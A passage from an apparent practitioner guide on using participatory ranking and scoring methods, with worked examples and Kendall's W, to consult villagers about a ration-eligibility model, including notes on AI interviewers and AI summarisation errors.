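Community health workers contributed a lot to the last two versions by advising on how people in the area address one another and picking the most suitable voice.

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is large, but its cause is unclear. Maurya assigned the methods to volunteers according to what was practical rather than at random, so the women who spoke to the AI may have differed from the rest. The "hmm" version did not do significantly better than the other reassuring one. The study also had no human interviewer who was free to be patient and kind, since the volunteers with paper forms had to follow a fixed script. Women may have liked the AI's manner, or may have preferred not to discuss contraception with a local volunteer.

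Maurya measured how many questions the women answered but did not test whether the answers were true or carefully considered. Across all six methods, only 86 of the 315 women answered the final question, about having another child.

Neither the women nor the health workers knew that the voice belonged to an AI. Maurya withheld this because explaining AI to people with little experience of it might have confused them. She acknowledges that withholding it weakened their consent. The study had no formal approval from an ethics board, although the women agreed aloud to take part and could stop at any time.

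In the ration village, the same secrecy would defeat the purpose of the exercise. The organisers would be hiding from people that the questions came from a talking computer, while asking them whether a machine may make decisions about their food. If the organisers can't explain the talking computer to the villagers, they probably haven't explained the ration model either.

Villagers who are told they are talking to an AI might be polite about machines, as the men in Bangalore were about the interviewer's phone. They might also think that the voice and the ration model are the same system, and that they could lose their grain by giving a wrong answer. Maurya plans a follow-up study comparing women who know they are talking to an AI with women who do not, which should show how much disclosure changes what people say.

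An AI interviewer may also narrow the discussion. Maurya's system checked each reply against a list of valid answers and asked again if it found no match. If a woman said that the office should not use a model at all, and that answer was not on the list, the system would repeat the question, whereas a human facilitator would ask her why.

The method seems better suited to simple questions of fact after the groups have met, such as whether anyone visited a family before its grain ration stopped. At the start of each call, the organisers should say that the voice is a computer, explain who will keep the recording, and offer a conversation with a person instead. They should also count the women the calls do not reach. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that Kenyan women are up to 25 percent less likely than men to get climate advice through digital services, partly because fewer of them have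 phones. A woman in the ration village who shares a phone with her husband may get the call only when he is sitting next to her.

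## Ranking and scoring the ways of governing the system

A group that feels free to talk may suggest a dozen ways to run the ration model better. The food office can't adopt them all, and some will conflict. PRA's ranking and scoring tools let people use objects on the ground to compare these options. People list their worries and possible remedies, compare the remedies two at a time, score them in a grid, and may finish by dividing a fixed number of seeds among the remedies.

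Officials tend to remember the numbers and forget how people arrived at them. Ranking began as a way to get farmers to explain their preferences. Fielding, Riley and Oyejola reviewed training manuals and papers on PRA in *Ranks are statistics* and found that practitioners seemed to be using rankings more and more to justify decisions.

### Listing worries and remedies

The facilitator asks what worries people about how the office checks the ration list. Someone puts down an object for each answer, such as an empty bowl for a missed meal or a padlock for an office that never opens. When nobody has anything to add, the group goes back to each object and suggests what might help. PRA practitioners call this free listing. The facilitator should hold back her own suggestions until the end, because people may otherwise choose from hers.

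The list may then be too long to compare. *Participatory Evaluation of Rice* (1995) describes an exercise that used beans to score 50 varieties of rice on several criteria. A second round worked better, mainly because it had only 13 varieties. Even 13 would be too many for a two-hour meeting about rations, and four or five is more realistic.

Whoever shortens the list can easily lose good ideas. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked 40 Americans online who should do what about ten harms that generative AI might cause in the news media, such as misinformation and lost jobs. They combined similar answers, dropped most of those that no policy could carry out, and kept 228 proposals. One answer they dropped was that families and friends should help people addicted to AI-made content. A villager might also think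 of her neighbours before she thinks of the food office. The group should therefore combine similar ideas itself by moving objects together, and anyone should be free to move them apart again.

The number of people who mention an idea is also a poor guide to its value. In the American study, a proposal to require technology companies to get users' consent to train personalisation algorithms came up only once, but the people who rated the proposals in a second survey gave it one of the highest priorities for preventing a loss of control. If only one woman in the ration village suggests a remedy, it should stay on the ground until the others have considered it.

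Suppose that four options remain:

- A. An officer visits a family before the office removes it from the list.
- B. A village committee hears appeals from families whose grain has stopped.
- C. An official reads out the list of flagged families at a village assembly, where anyone can object.
- D. The office stops using the model, and the village officer checks the list by hand again.

### Comparing options two at a time

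Conway (1988), in *Pairwise ranking in Ethiopia*, describes an early trial of pairwise ranking in Wollo Province. His team picked six trees that people used for reforestation and wrote the name of each on a square of paper. They then laid two squares at a time in front of three farmers and asked:

1. Which of these is more useful?
2. Why?
3. Is the other one better in any way?
4. Is there anything else to say about this pair?

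After 15 pairs, the farmers' favourite was the African olive, which gave them tool handles, termite-resistant timber and smokeless firewood. Two kinds of eucalyptus came next. A forester on the team compared the same trees and put both eucalyptuses ahead of the olive, because he judged them by how easily they grew in a nursery, how many survived and how much wood they yielded. A food officer might similarly rank the options for the ration model by how many cases each would clear in a month. Two of Conway's three farmers chaired local organisations, so poorer farmers might have ranked the trees differently.

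In the ration village, a sandal could stand for the visit, a ring of stones for the committee, a drum for the assembly, and a phone lying face down for stopping the model. Four options make six pairs. A group of landless women might answer like this:

| Pair | Choice | Reason | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit or committee | Visit | The village head would run the committee. | Resistance to pressure from the powerful |
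| Visit or assembly | Visit | Everyone would hear that the office takes us for cheats. | Privacy |
| Committee or assembly | Assembly | Each hearing would cost us a day's wages. | Few lost workdays |
| Committee or stop | Stop | The village head again | Resistance to pressure |
| Assembly or stop | Stop | The shame again | Privacy |
| Visit or stop | No agreement | Some women trust a visiting officer more than the old village officer, and others don't. | Resistance to pressure |

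The women's reasons supply three criteria for judging the options, and Conway's third question adds a fourth, speed. When the facilitator asks if the assembly is better than the visit in any way, a woman says it would settle the matter in one evening, while an officer might take months to come. Speed might not have come up if the facilitator had asked only about the winner of each pair.

The order the comparisons produce deserves less attention. Fielding and colleagues warn that an option can win all its comparisons by luck. If the women compared four options and settled each pair by tossing a coin, some option would beat the other three half the time.

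Some pairs make no sense to the people comparing them. In *Direct matrix ranking (DMR) in Kenya and West Bengal*, Chambers (1988) recalls a respondent who said he could not compare two kinds of rice because he planted them on different sorts of land. The team dropped the pairs and asked what was good and bad about each variety. A woman in the ration village could similarly object that she wants both a visit and an appeal, because the visit comes before the grain stops and the appeal comes afterwards. The facilitator should then add "A and B together" to the list.

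### Twenty-five farmers and three kinds of millet

In Kenya, Chambers and Conway listed the criteria from pairwise choices down the side of a table and the trees across the top. Informants then ranked the trees on one criterion at a time. In matrix scoring, informants give each option a number of seeds or beans instead of a rank, which also shows how much better they think one option is than another.

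Drinkwater (1993), in *Sorting fact from opinion*, describes one matrix in unusual detail. In September 1991, ten agricultural researchers met 25 farmers, nine of them women, in Zambia's Northern Province. They compared three varieties of finger millet, which people there cook as a stiff porridge called nshima and brew into beer. Mutubila was a local white millet and mwangwe a local red one. Lima was a new, reddish variety that the researchers' own programme had introduced.

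The farmers took 20 to 30 minutes to list 16 criteria for judging a millet. The researchers wrote these on a large sheet of paper on the floor and put a heap of each variety's grain at the top. Two farmers at a time came forward and gave each variety between one and five beans on one criterion. If others disagreed, everyone discussed the score until they reached a consensus. Filling the 48 cells took nearly two hours.

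Participants did not keep to the limit of five. One woman said Lima yielded so much that it deserved six, and a man then threw down seven beans for the taste of beer made from mutubila. This was surprising because farmers in the area usually said red millet made the best beer.

The liveliest argument was about birds. One pair of farmers said that birds preferred white grain because it was softer, and another said that red grain was easier for them to see. Most people had an opinion, but few had looked closely. Then a woman said that her father had sown all three varieties together, and that when she separated them at harvest, the white mutubila had suffered least. The others accepted her scores. One family's harvest is weak evidence, but all three varieties had been exposed to the same birds. The *Editorial* of RRA Notes (1993), the journal that published the study, notes that the farmers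 had definite ideas about what counted as evidence. A facilitator in the ration village could encourage the same attention to evidence by asking who has ever had a visit from a food officer, and how long it took.

The farmers then gave each criterion a weight between a half and ten. Multiplying the scores by these weights and adding up the results gave 325 for mutubila, 301 for Lima and 252 for mwangwe. Taste in beer had a weight of ten, so the man's two extra beans, if the others let them stand, accounted for 20 of the 24 points between mutubila and Lima.

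The reasons were more useful than the totals. The farmers also placed the highest value on the range of soils a variety would grow in, which favoured the red millets. These also survive early planting, so families can harvest them from late January, when food is short. Agronomists who had selected local varieties for yield had not realised how much this mattered. Drinkwater concluded that the farmers were better off with all three varieties than with any one of them, which a ranking with mutubila at the top would not show.

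Lima's scores call for some caution. One extended family gave most of them, because the other farmers had mixed their Lima seed with the rest of their millet. That family knew the variety best, but it was also hosting the meeting for the researchers who had introduced Lima.

A letter in the same issue of RRA Notes describes a village exercise in Zimbabwe that Louise Fortmann had planned around a matrix of trees. A stand-in facilitator dropped the matrix and instead asked the villagers what they would like to ask the experts. All the questions came from old men in the local elite.

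### The landless women's matrix

The landless women now score their four options on the four criteria, with one to five seeds in each cell. They phrase every criterion so that more seeds are better, which is why the last one is "few lost workdays". At the Zambian farmers' pace of two and a half minutes a cell, the grid would take about 40 minutes.

| Option | Speed | Resistance to pressure | Privacy | Few lost workdays | Total | Total if speed counts three times |
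|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Officer visits first | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| B. Committee hears appeals | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| C. List read at assembly | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| D. Model stopped | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 21 |

The food office could report that landless women prefer visits, by 16 seeds to 15. But this total gives speed the same weight as privacy, and a woman with no savings might think speed matters more. Giving speed more weight can change the winner even if the women's scores stay the same. If speed counts twice, visits and D tie at 18. If it counts three times, D wins by 21 to 20. If it counts six times, the assembly comes first with 31, although it has only one seed for privacy.

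Speed can easily get extra weight by accident. If the women had listed "a quick answer" and "a short wait" as separate criteria and scored them alike, speed would have counted twice. Shanmugam, Palchamy and colleagues (1993) write in *Measuring agroecosystems properties*, "Scoring of any kind involves implicit weighting." *Direct Matrix Ranking (DMR) in Kenya and West Bengal* also lists the failure to handle weightings among the method's weaknesses.

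The farmers in Zambia handled this by giving each criterion a value, and the women could do the same. But adding up the seeds also assumes that a seed means the same thing wherever it is placed, which is a harder problem. The women gave the visit only two seeds for speed because an officer rarely comes to the village. Under option A, the family keeps its grain while it waits. Under option B, the grain has already stopped, so the family may miss a meal for every day before the hearing. No single weight for speed can be right for both options, because delay does much more harm under option B.

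A total also lets a high score make up for a very low one. The assembly's four seeds for speed offset its one seed for privacy, but a widow who would have to hear her name read out as a suspected cheat may reject the assembly however fast it is. The facilitator should point to each cell with a single seed and ask whether it rules the option out.

Shanmugam and colleagues call this kind of questioning "interviewing the matrices". They had watched a farming couple in Tamil Nadu, the Marappans, use flowers to score seven plots of land over ten years, and then asked why some cells had more flowers than others. The couple said they preferred mango with groundnut because it brought in plenty of cash in every year but the worst. When the researchers asked for a similar comparison of a richer and a poorer farmer's plots, Mr Marappan made a much smaller grid and admitted that he could not judge all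 the years. A facilitator should welcome an answer like that and leave the cell empty rather than press for a guess.

The women won't always agree on a score. DESIRE's *Step 4* describes land-management workshops in Morocco where a score stood only if participants could justify it and everyone accepted it, which sometimes took a long discussion. Workshops in Turkey averaged the scores instead. Under the Moroccan rule, people have to give reasons, but one determined person can wear down the rest. With averaging, if half the women gave two seeds and half gave five, the result would be 3.5, which reflects neither group's view. The facilitator could leave both piles in the cell and ask each side to explain.

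### When to rank and when to score

Ranking is quicker than scoring and suits decisions where only the order matters. If an officer can visit 5 of the 20 flagged families this week, the group only has to say which kinds of household the officer should visit first.

A rank does not show how far apart two options are. Maxwell and Bart (1995), in *Beyond ranking*, illustrate this with the salaries of a minister, a permanent secretary and a night watchman. These rank first, second and third, but the gap between second and third is presumably much bigger than the gap between first and second. Adding ranks together therefore makes no sense, even if the criteria are given different weights. Five of the 15 exercises that Maxwell and Bart reviewed added ranks anyway.

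Fielding and colleagues say that tied options should each get the average of the places they occupy, so two options tied for first each get 1.5. When they corrected a published ranking of six vegetables this way, onions moved from last place to joint fourth. They also recommend giving an option the worst rank when a criterion does not apply to it. That may work for vegetables, but a woman may decline to score the committee because she is afraid of the village head. The note-taker should record that the score is missing and, if she is willing to give it, her reason.

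Scores show the size of a difference, but Maxwell and Bart found that their totals can mislead too. They describe how a group of Ethiopian women compared six grains on six criteria, with ten points to share out on each. The women then put the grains in order, taking into account how much each criterion mattered to them. Adding up their points gives a different order:

| Grain | Total points | The women's own order |
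|---|---|---|
| Teff | 13 | 1 |
| Wheat | 16 | 2 |
| Sorghum | 7 | 3 |
| Maize | 10 | 4 |
| Barley | 10 | 5 |
| Millet | 4 | 6 |

A food agency that relied on the total scores would have sent wheat instead of teff and undervalued sorghum. Maxwell and Bart therefore recommend asking people for their own overall ranking when a decision requires one. In the ration village, the facilitator should ask for this ranking after the scoring, without announcing the totals first. If the landless women rank D above A, the facilitator can ask them what the scoring left out.

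### A fixed supply of seeds

The landless women used free scoring, so they could give every option five seeds on every criterion. Free scoring works badly when people think nearly everything matters, as they may have in the Ghanaian poll. With a fixed supply of seeds, giving one to an option means withholding it from another. The women handed out 16 seeds for "few lost workdays". With only ten, they would have had to decide which options deserved them most.

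In proportional piling, people divide a fixed number of counters among several things, without a grid, to show their relative size or importance. Jayakaran (2002) describes a version with ten seeds, in which villagers show how many families run short of food, and for how many months of the year. Jayakaran finds that handling the seeds shifts attention away from the outsider and often makes people more willing to disagree.

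For the ration model, a group could divide 20 seeds among its worries, putting nine on losing grain by mistake, five on a long wait, four on shame and two on cheats who keep their ration. The food office would learn that most of the group's concern is about mistakes and delay, but not how worried the group is overall, because people who are terrified and people who hardly care both get 20 seeds. Empty piles are also ambiguous. The Ethiopian women gave barley no points for cash value, although it does sell, because they had spent their points on other grains.

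Community First Development's *The Ten Seed Technique*, a guide for practitioners, says the discussion matters more than the number of seeds. It adds that if different people repeat the exercise, the piles may differ only because the participants are different.

Maxwell and Bart tried two further methods that organisers could adapt. In one, they asked the Ethiopian women to choose between different quantities, and the women still preferred one measure of teff to two of wheat. A facilitator could ask the landless women whether they would still choose a visit if it took two weeks, a month or three months. Knowing when they would change their minds would be more useful to the office than knowing that they gave speed two seeds.

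In the other method, the women used tokens to shop at realistic prices. When they had two tokens each, to represent a good year, they spent half of them on teff. When they had one each, to represent a bad year, they spent only a fifth on teff and half on wheat, which was cheaper. People's choices about the ration model may also depend on the season. A family that would accept a slow visit after the harvest may want the fastest option during the rains.

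### When majorities go round in a circle

If a group can't agree, the facilitator may be tempted to put each pair of options to a vote. This can fail even when every person has a clear order of preference. Suppose that three women rank three of the options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | Visit | Assembly | Stop |
| Second woman | Assembly | Stop | Visit |
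| Third woman | Stop | Visit | Assembly |

The group prefers the visit to the assembly, the assembly to stopping the model, and stopping the model to the visit, each by two votes to one, so it has no favourite. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the group first chooses between the assembly and stopping the model, the assembly wins, then loses to the visit. If it first chooses between the visit and the assembly, the visit wins, then loses to stopping the model. A facilitator who wanted visits could get them by choosing the first order, and nobody would have reason to complain about any single vote.

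Such cycles may not be common. If three people ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear one time in 18, and neighbours often have shared reasons that make their rankings more alike. But a facilitator who stops after two votes will never find a cycle, so she should hold all three. If the results form a cycle, the note-taker should record it with each woman's reasons.

Even one person's preferences may not fit a consistent ranking. Conway asked a farmer to compare eight garden crops and found that he preferred chilli to chat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, and chat to coffee. Yet the farmer could not choose between chilli and coffee, because chilli was a basic ingredient of stew and coffee brought in cash. Conway's team left the ranking unresolved and concluded that new villages should offer farmers a wide range of crops, much as Drinkwater did with millet.

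### Who decides what is on the list

If the organisers had left out option D, visits would have won the landless women's matrix by 16 to 11. The food office could then have reported, truthfully, that the women's favourite option was one that kept the model. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that defining the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power. That power is easy to use on people who have never seen the full list of options.

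"Stop using the model" should therefore be in the grid from the start. If it is missing, a woman who wants it can only give low scores to everything else, and the office may mistake those scores for general grumbling. If the office has already refused to stop, the option can stay in the grid, marked as unavailable.

Groups also need to be able to add their own options. Conway's team chose the six trees themselves, and asked the farmers only at the end if anything was missing. The farmers then named a hard timber for furniture that they thought would be better than the juniper on the list. Organisers in the ration village should ask if anything is missing before the scoring starts, and leave a row or two of the grid empty for ideas that come up during it.

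A deployer who would rather not include "stop" could cite Barnett and colleagues' second survey, in which 86 people rated the proposals about AI in the news. They gave each proposal they saw a low, medium or high priority, and said how far they agreed with it. "Ban" and "limit" were by far the most common words in the lowest-rated proposals. But the respondents were Americans recruited online, and the sample was not representative. Most of them could presumably choose another newspaper, whereas a ration family has no such choice. They could also rate as many proposals as they liked a high priority, and 48 percent of their ratings were high and only 19 percent low. Most importantly, the researchers could learn that bans were unpopular only because they had included bans on the list.

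The survey's averages also hide some sharp disagreements. One proposal, that news publishers should limit their use of AI, had an average priority of 2.62 out of 3, but people differed widely on whether they agreed with it. They gave ratings without reasons, so it is hard to tell why they disagreed, whereas people scoring the proposals together around a grid could have asked each other.

Organisers should also avoid offering options that the deployer cannot carry out. *Women prefer lunchtime* (Euler 1995) describes an exercise in Bangladesh in which villagers used pieces of brick to rank the best times for visits from project supervisors. Both women's groups chose one to three in the afternoon, after they had finished cooking. The supervisors' working hours were added to the chart only afterwards. The staff took their lunch break at the time the women had chosen and also had to travel, so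 they could hardly ever have come then.

Even so, a chart limited to convenient hours would have hidden that the working day did not suit women. Euler suggested repeating the exercise elsewhere and then asking the government to change the hours. The organisers of the ration exercise should similarly find out whether the food office can't do something or won't. A district officer who can't switch off the state's software might still have the power to ignore its flags. In that case, option D should say "the district office ignores the model's flags", which the officer could carry out.

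Each option should also include who will act and by when. "An officer visits" got two seeds for speed because the women expected to wait for months. If the food office promises a visit within two weeks, that is a new option and needs its own row in the grid.

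## Comparing groups and checking the scores

The landless women's matrix records what one small group thinks of four options, but the food office will want to know what the village thinks. After five groups have met, the organisers may have five matrices with different options and criteria, and different words for the same thing. They can make the matrices easier to compare, but only by taking some decisions away from the people who fill them in.

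### What every group should score

*How to generate statistics and influence policy using participatory methods in research* (Barahona and Levy, 2003) describes this problem in Malawi, where donors wanted a government programme to give its free seed and fertiliser only to the poorest farmers. A research team let each village sort its households into its own categories of wealth and poverty. One village classed 139 of its 181 households, or 77 percent, as "poor". Another made six categories, including "the poor", "the very, very poor" and "the elderly", and put only 10 percent of households under "the poor". Nobody could tell from these percentages which village was poorer.

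The following year a team asked every village to use three fixed categories: households with enough food from one harvest to the next, those whose food lasts until about Christmas, and those that run short sooner. The team chose food because people in earlier discussions had treated it as a key sign of poverty. Using the same categories everywhere let the researchers add up the villages' results, and they reported that 32 percent of households were in the hungriest category. But they no longer learned why a village might put old people or families with orphans in a category of their own.

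The organisers of the ration exercise could fix part of the grid and leave the rest open. They would first meet with two or three groups to find out which options and criteria people raise. Every group would then score options A to D on the same four criteria, with the same wording and the same number of seeds, and would still have empty rows and columns for its own ideas. If the landowning men add an option E, it stays in their record, but the organisers compare the groups only on A to D. They can also take E back to the groups that have already met.

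Participants still give up some control when researchers need comparable numbers. A group that cares about bribes but not speed will spend ten minutes scoring speed anyway. The Malawi teams also marked household cards with codes that only the researchers understood, so that later groups would not copy earlier ones. Someone at a training workshop asked, "Is the card game participatory if it has so much to hide?" Barahona and Levy admit they don't have a clear answer. They suggest telling people at the start that some things will stay hidden, then explaining everything at the end and letting people correct what they said.

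They also acknowledge that they analysed the data after leaving and did not share the analysis with the villages. When researchers returned to some of the villages a year later, people complained that nothing had improved. The government had cut the number of packs by almost half. Chambers, who took an interest in this work, writes that whether such statistics empower local people depends partly on officials' attitudes and on whether policy changes as a result. If the food office has no use for a comparison between groups, the organisers have no reason to fix anything.

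### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

Suppose three groups have scored the four options and then put them in order, with 1 as the favourite:

| Option | Landless women | Landless men | Landowning men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Officer visits first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B. Committee hears appeals | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| C. List read at assembly | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D. Model stopped | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

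Kendall's coefficient of concordance, or W, measures how far several rankings agree, on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of groups, n is the number of options, and S measures how spread out the totals are. If every group gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If the groups' differences cancel out, the totals are all equal and W is 0. For the three groups, the calculation runs as follows:

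1. The mean of the four totals is 7.5.
2. The totals differ from the mean by −1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5.
3. The squares of these differences are 2.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so S = 5.
4. With m = 3 and n = 4, W = (12 × 5) / (9 × 60) = 0.11.

For the two landless groups alone, the totals are 3, 8, 6 and 3, with a mean of 5. S is then 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 18, and W = (12 × 18) / (4 × 60) = 0.90.

The single figure of 0.11 for the village hides both agreement and a conflict of interest. The two landless groups nearly agree, while the landowning men's order is the exact reverse of the landless men's. The landowners may like the committee because they expect to sit on it, which is the reason the landless women gave for opposing it. A food office that reported only the 0.11 could say that the villagers can't agree, and then do as it liked.

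Adding up the ranks also hides differences between groups. The totals put visits first and the committee last, even though the committee had supporters. If the organisers had instead met the landless women and two groups of landowning men with the same views, the committee would have come first. The pooled order depends on how many groups of each kind the organisers convened.

W is also easy to misread, because groups that rank at random will sometimes agree by luck. The average W for random rankings is 1 divided by the number of groups, or 0.33 for three groups and 0.50 for two. So 0.11 is less agreement than chance would usually produce, which suggests that the groups have opposing preferences. The 0.90 is only weak evidence of agreement, since two groups ranking four options at random would agree at least that closely one time in six. Three groups are too few for a useful significance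 test, so the organisers should present W only as a description of the groups that met.

### Cattle disease in southern Sudan

Vets have used these methods more systematically than anyone consulting people about AI. In participatory epidemiology, they learn about animal disease from livestock keepers, often by asking many groups to fill in the same matrix. *Validation of Participatory Appraisal for Use in Animal Health Information Systems* (Catley, 2003) tested this in southern Sudan, where Nuer and Dinka herders had complained for years about *liei*, a disease that made adult cattle slowly waste away.

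Catley first asked 12 Nuer chiefs and cattle-camp leaders to compare five diseases two at a time, which produced a list of 11 signs and nine causes. He then used this list, unchanged, with 12 groups of four to nine herders. For each sign and cause, each group divided 20 seeds among the five diseases. Seven Dinka groups later did the same with a similar list.

Catley calculated W separately for each row. Among the Nuer groups it was 0.89 for loss of tail hair and 0.76 for coughing, and he classed the agreement as strong for nine of the 11 signs. For the cause "grazing wet grass", W was only 0.02, because some herders took the phrase to mean flooded pasture and others dew or recent rain. Catley clarified the phrase before he worked with the Dinka groups, whose W for the same cause was 0.57. Because these were different people, the clearer wording may not explain the whole increase.

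A low W may therefore mean that groups answered different questions. In the ration village, one group might take "an officer visits" to mean that he goes to each family's house, while another expects him to sit at the ration shop for a morning. The facilitator should ask each group to describe the visit before concluding that the groups disagree.

Catley also checked the herders' answers against outside facts. To see whether people understood the method, he had included two diseases that vets already knew well. The herders gave one of them, a lung disease, a median of 19 of the 20 seeds for coughing. He then examined 13 wasting cattle after slaughter. At least nine had more than one kind of parasite, which fitted the Nuer herders' account of two forms of liei, one linked to biting flies and the other to liver flukes. But, as in wealth ranking, people who agreed could all miss the same thing.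 Eleven of the 13 animals also had blood flukes, which the herders who watched never identified.

Even these checks involved a lot of judgement. Laboratory tests for several of the diseases often miss infections, and Catley concedes that his main measure of validity was veterinary opinion, including his own.

The numbers were also only half of his method. After each scoring, he asked open questions about the piles of seeds, which is how he learned that the Nuer recognised two forms of liei. He warns that as researchers standardise their forms, the space for discussion disappears. A facilitator in the ration village with five grids to fill by Friday will be tempted to do the scoring and skip the questions.

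### Counting households in Malawi

The Malawi researchers called their work "research using participatory methods", and others call it "participatory statistics". They chose villages at random, gave every team the same field manual and always worked in at least 20 villages, so they could generalise to the whole country.

Barahona and Levy tried to establish how many people lived in rural Malawi. The 1998 census had counted 8.5 million, but far more households had registered for free seed than the census had found. In 54 villages, residents mapped every household and researchers then visited each one. The researchers scaled up the results and estimated a rural population of 11.5 million. Barahona and Levy suspected that the census count was too low, but the statistical office did not respond to their invitation to compare figures village by village. The next census, in 2008, counted about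 11 million rural people, fewer than the mapping had estimated eight years earlier. Unless both censuses missed a great many people, the mapping overestimated the population.

In another study, three groups in each of 21 villages went through the same household cards separately to judge who deserved a free pack: the committee that had chosen the recipients, some of the recipients, and some people who had received nothing. Across all the villages, the committees judged 68 percent of households deserving, the recipients 64 percent and the non-recipients 67 percent, but the programme had packs for only about a third.

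Groups within a single village often disagreed, even though the national figures look like a consensus. In Makuta, the committee thought 78 percent of households deserved a pack, the recipients 41 percent and the non-recipients 100 percent. Readers can see these differences because Barahona and Levy published the figures for each village and group. The researchers recommended enough packs for 80 percent of households, partly to allow for such disagreements. With averages alone, they might have recommended packs for two-thirds of households and left many families feeling cheated.

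### When there is no right answer

According to Chambers, four groups in a Tamil Nadu village counted its population by different methods in 1991, and all four arrived at 355. If one group had got a different number, somebody would have made a mistake, because the village has only one population. But if the landless women prefer visits and the landowning men prefer a committee, neither group is necessarily mistaken, and no census or post-mortem could settle the difference.

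In his thesis, Catley treated agreement as a sign of reliability only for matters that all the herders could be expected to know, such as the signs of a disease. He expected their estimates of how much disease there was in their own herds to differ, and did not use agreement to test them. Preferences about the ration model are more like these estimates, because they differ with people's circumstances. A low W therefore reflects differences within the village rather than a fault in the method.

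Vets have also used PRA to ask about preferences. Catley and Admassu list matrix scoring as a way to find out which methods of disease control people prefer, and why. In Kenya, Catley helped run a workshop where representatives of four Orma villages ranked four ways to deal with a cattle disease spread by tsetse flies. All four villages ranked better use of drugs first and insecticide poured onto the animals second, and three ranked fly traps last. Their published rankings give a W of 0.93. The representatives may have agreed partly because they had heard the same presentations beforehand.

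The research institute behind the workshop had asked a donor for money to set traps. It also ranked the options by how willing it was to support them, and put better use of drugs last. Herders could treat their own cattle with drugs, whereas traps needed the whole village to organise. After some discussion, the institute agreed to rewrite its proposal around the drugs, though Catley says it was less committed to the change than the villagers were. The food office should likewise rank options A to D before it sees the villagers' rankings, so that everyone can see where its interests differ from theirs.

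Barahona and Levy argue that volunteers can supply reliable information about a whole village as long as it is common knowledge, but that researchers should not present what volunteers say about themselves as typical of everyone. Preferences are information about oneself, so the organisers can report that six landless women put visits first, but not that landless women across the village do, and certainly not across the district.

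The organisers can still check what lies behind a preference. If the landless women reject the committee because they think the village head would chair it, the organisers can find out who would. They can also ask a second group of landless women to rank the options with a different facilitator. If the two groups' rankings differ greatly, the facilitator may have influenced them, or landless women may disagree with one another more than one group suggested.

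It also helps to go back and ask people about conflicting answers. Chambers describes two teams in Nepal that had collected conflicting information about farming seasons. They returned the next day, told the villagers that the answers differed and asked for help, and the villagers argued it out. People can expect to end up with one answer about farming seasons, but when groups differ over the ration options, the facilitator should ask why and accept that they may still differ when she leaves.

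### Using AI to read the records

Five groups will produce many grids and about ten hours of talk, much of it in a local language, and the organisers may want AI to translate and summarise it. *Generative AI for Analyzing Participatory Rural Appraisal Data* (Sheshadri, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models of mid-2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 20 drawings by groups of rural women in India. Ten drawings showed an ideal village. In the other ten, the women had placed problems they could deal with themselves in an inner circle, those they could influence with help in a middle circle, and those that seemed beyond their control in an outer circle. The labels were in English, Hindi and Malayalam, sometimes mixed. The models had to list everything in each drawing, sort it under headings such as health or safety and, for the circle drawings, identify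 which circle each item was in.

All three models made mistakes in reading, translating and sorting. GPT-4o read what was probably "tower" as "flower", which a person would soon notice. Another of its errors was harder to spot. The women had written in the inner circle that they could help the old people in their village, but GPT-4o moved this to the middle circle, as if they needed outside help. One model reported that a drawing mentioned dowry when it didn't, and made up an explanation and a judgement of how serious the problem was. Anyone who knows rural India would find that entry plausible, so it could easily get into a report.

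The study provides little evidence of how often such errors happen. Sheshadri and colleagues rated each model's difficulties as high, medium or low without giving error rates, some of the photographs were poor, and the models had no field notes. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test summaries of recorded speech, which is probably the task organisers would most like to hand over to AI.

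Some information would be lost however well a model reads. A perfect translator would have turned the Nuer phrase into "grazing wet grass" whichever kind the herder meant, and the record would not have shown the confusion. If a woman in the ration village says "Let them come and look in my pot", a summary might read "supports home visits", which is accurate but leaves out her anger. A summary that keeps the most frequent points would also drop the remark that the assembly could settle a case in one evening, because only one woman made it. People lose information in the same way, as the team in western India did when it rewrote "house collapse".

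AI is safest for work that somebody can check against the original, such as copying seed counts from a photograph into a table, finding empty cells, or finding every point in a recording where people discuss privacy. If the organisers use it to summarise a discussion, the group should hear and correct the summary, as it did the notes. The organisers should ask the group before uploading a recording to any company's service. The food office should never receive the recordings, because its staff could search them in seconds for anyone who mentioned a bribe.

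### What to put in the report

Barahona and Levy's teams recorded their results on the same form in every village, noted why any community or group refused to take part, and printed their field manual with the final report. The ration exercise needs something shorter, but it should still allow a food officer, a journalist or a judge to check the conclusions. The organisers should include:

1. Attendance. For each group, they state how many people they invited and how many came, spoke, stayed silent or left early. They also say who facilitated, who translated and who paid.
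2. Refusals. They count the people and groups that declined, with any reasons these chose to give, and list the questions that a group would not score.
3. Wording. They give every option and criterion in the villagers' language and in translation, and say whether the organisers or a group proposed it.
4. Raw matrices. They print each group's grid as it stood on the ground, with its empty cells and divided piles, beside the group's own overall ranking. Totals and values of W come afterwards, with the number of groups behind them.
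5. Dissent. They describe what each minority wanted, inside a group as well as between groups, and give its reasons in its own words.
6. Use of AI. They list the steps that a model carried out and say who checked them.

Publishing this much could put people at risk. Barahona and Levy worry that a village or a participant might suffer for saying something unwelcome if the source became known. In the ration village, the head could soon work out which women had said that he would control the committee. The organisers should print only the reasons that each group agreed to release, and say where they have withheld a very small group's grid.

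## Turning the results into rules and reporting back

A food officer could agree with everything in the organisers' report and still run the ration model as before. The finding "Landless women prefer a visit before any removal" describes what some people want, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for acting on it. Somebody has to turn it into a rule that names an official, a deadline and a consequence, and then tell the villagers what the office decided.

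### From a score to a rule

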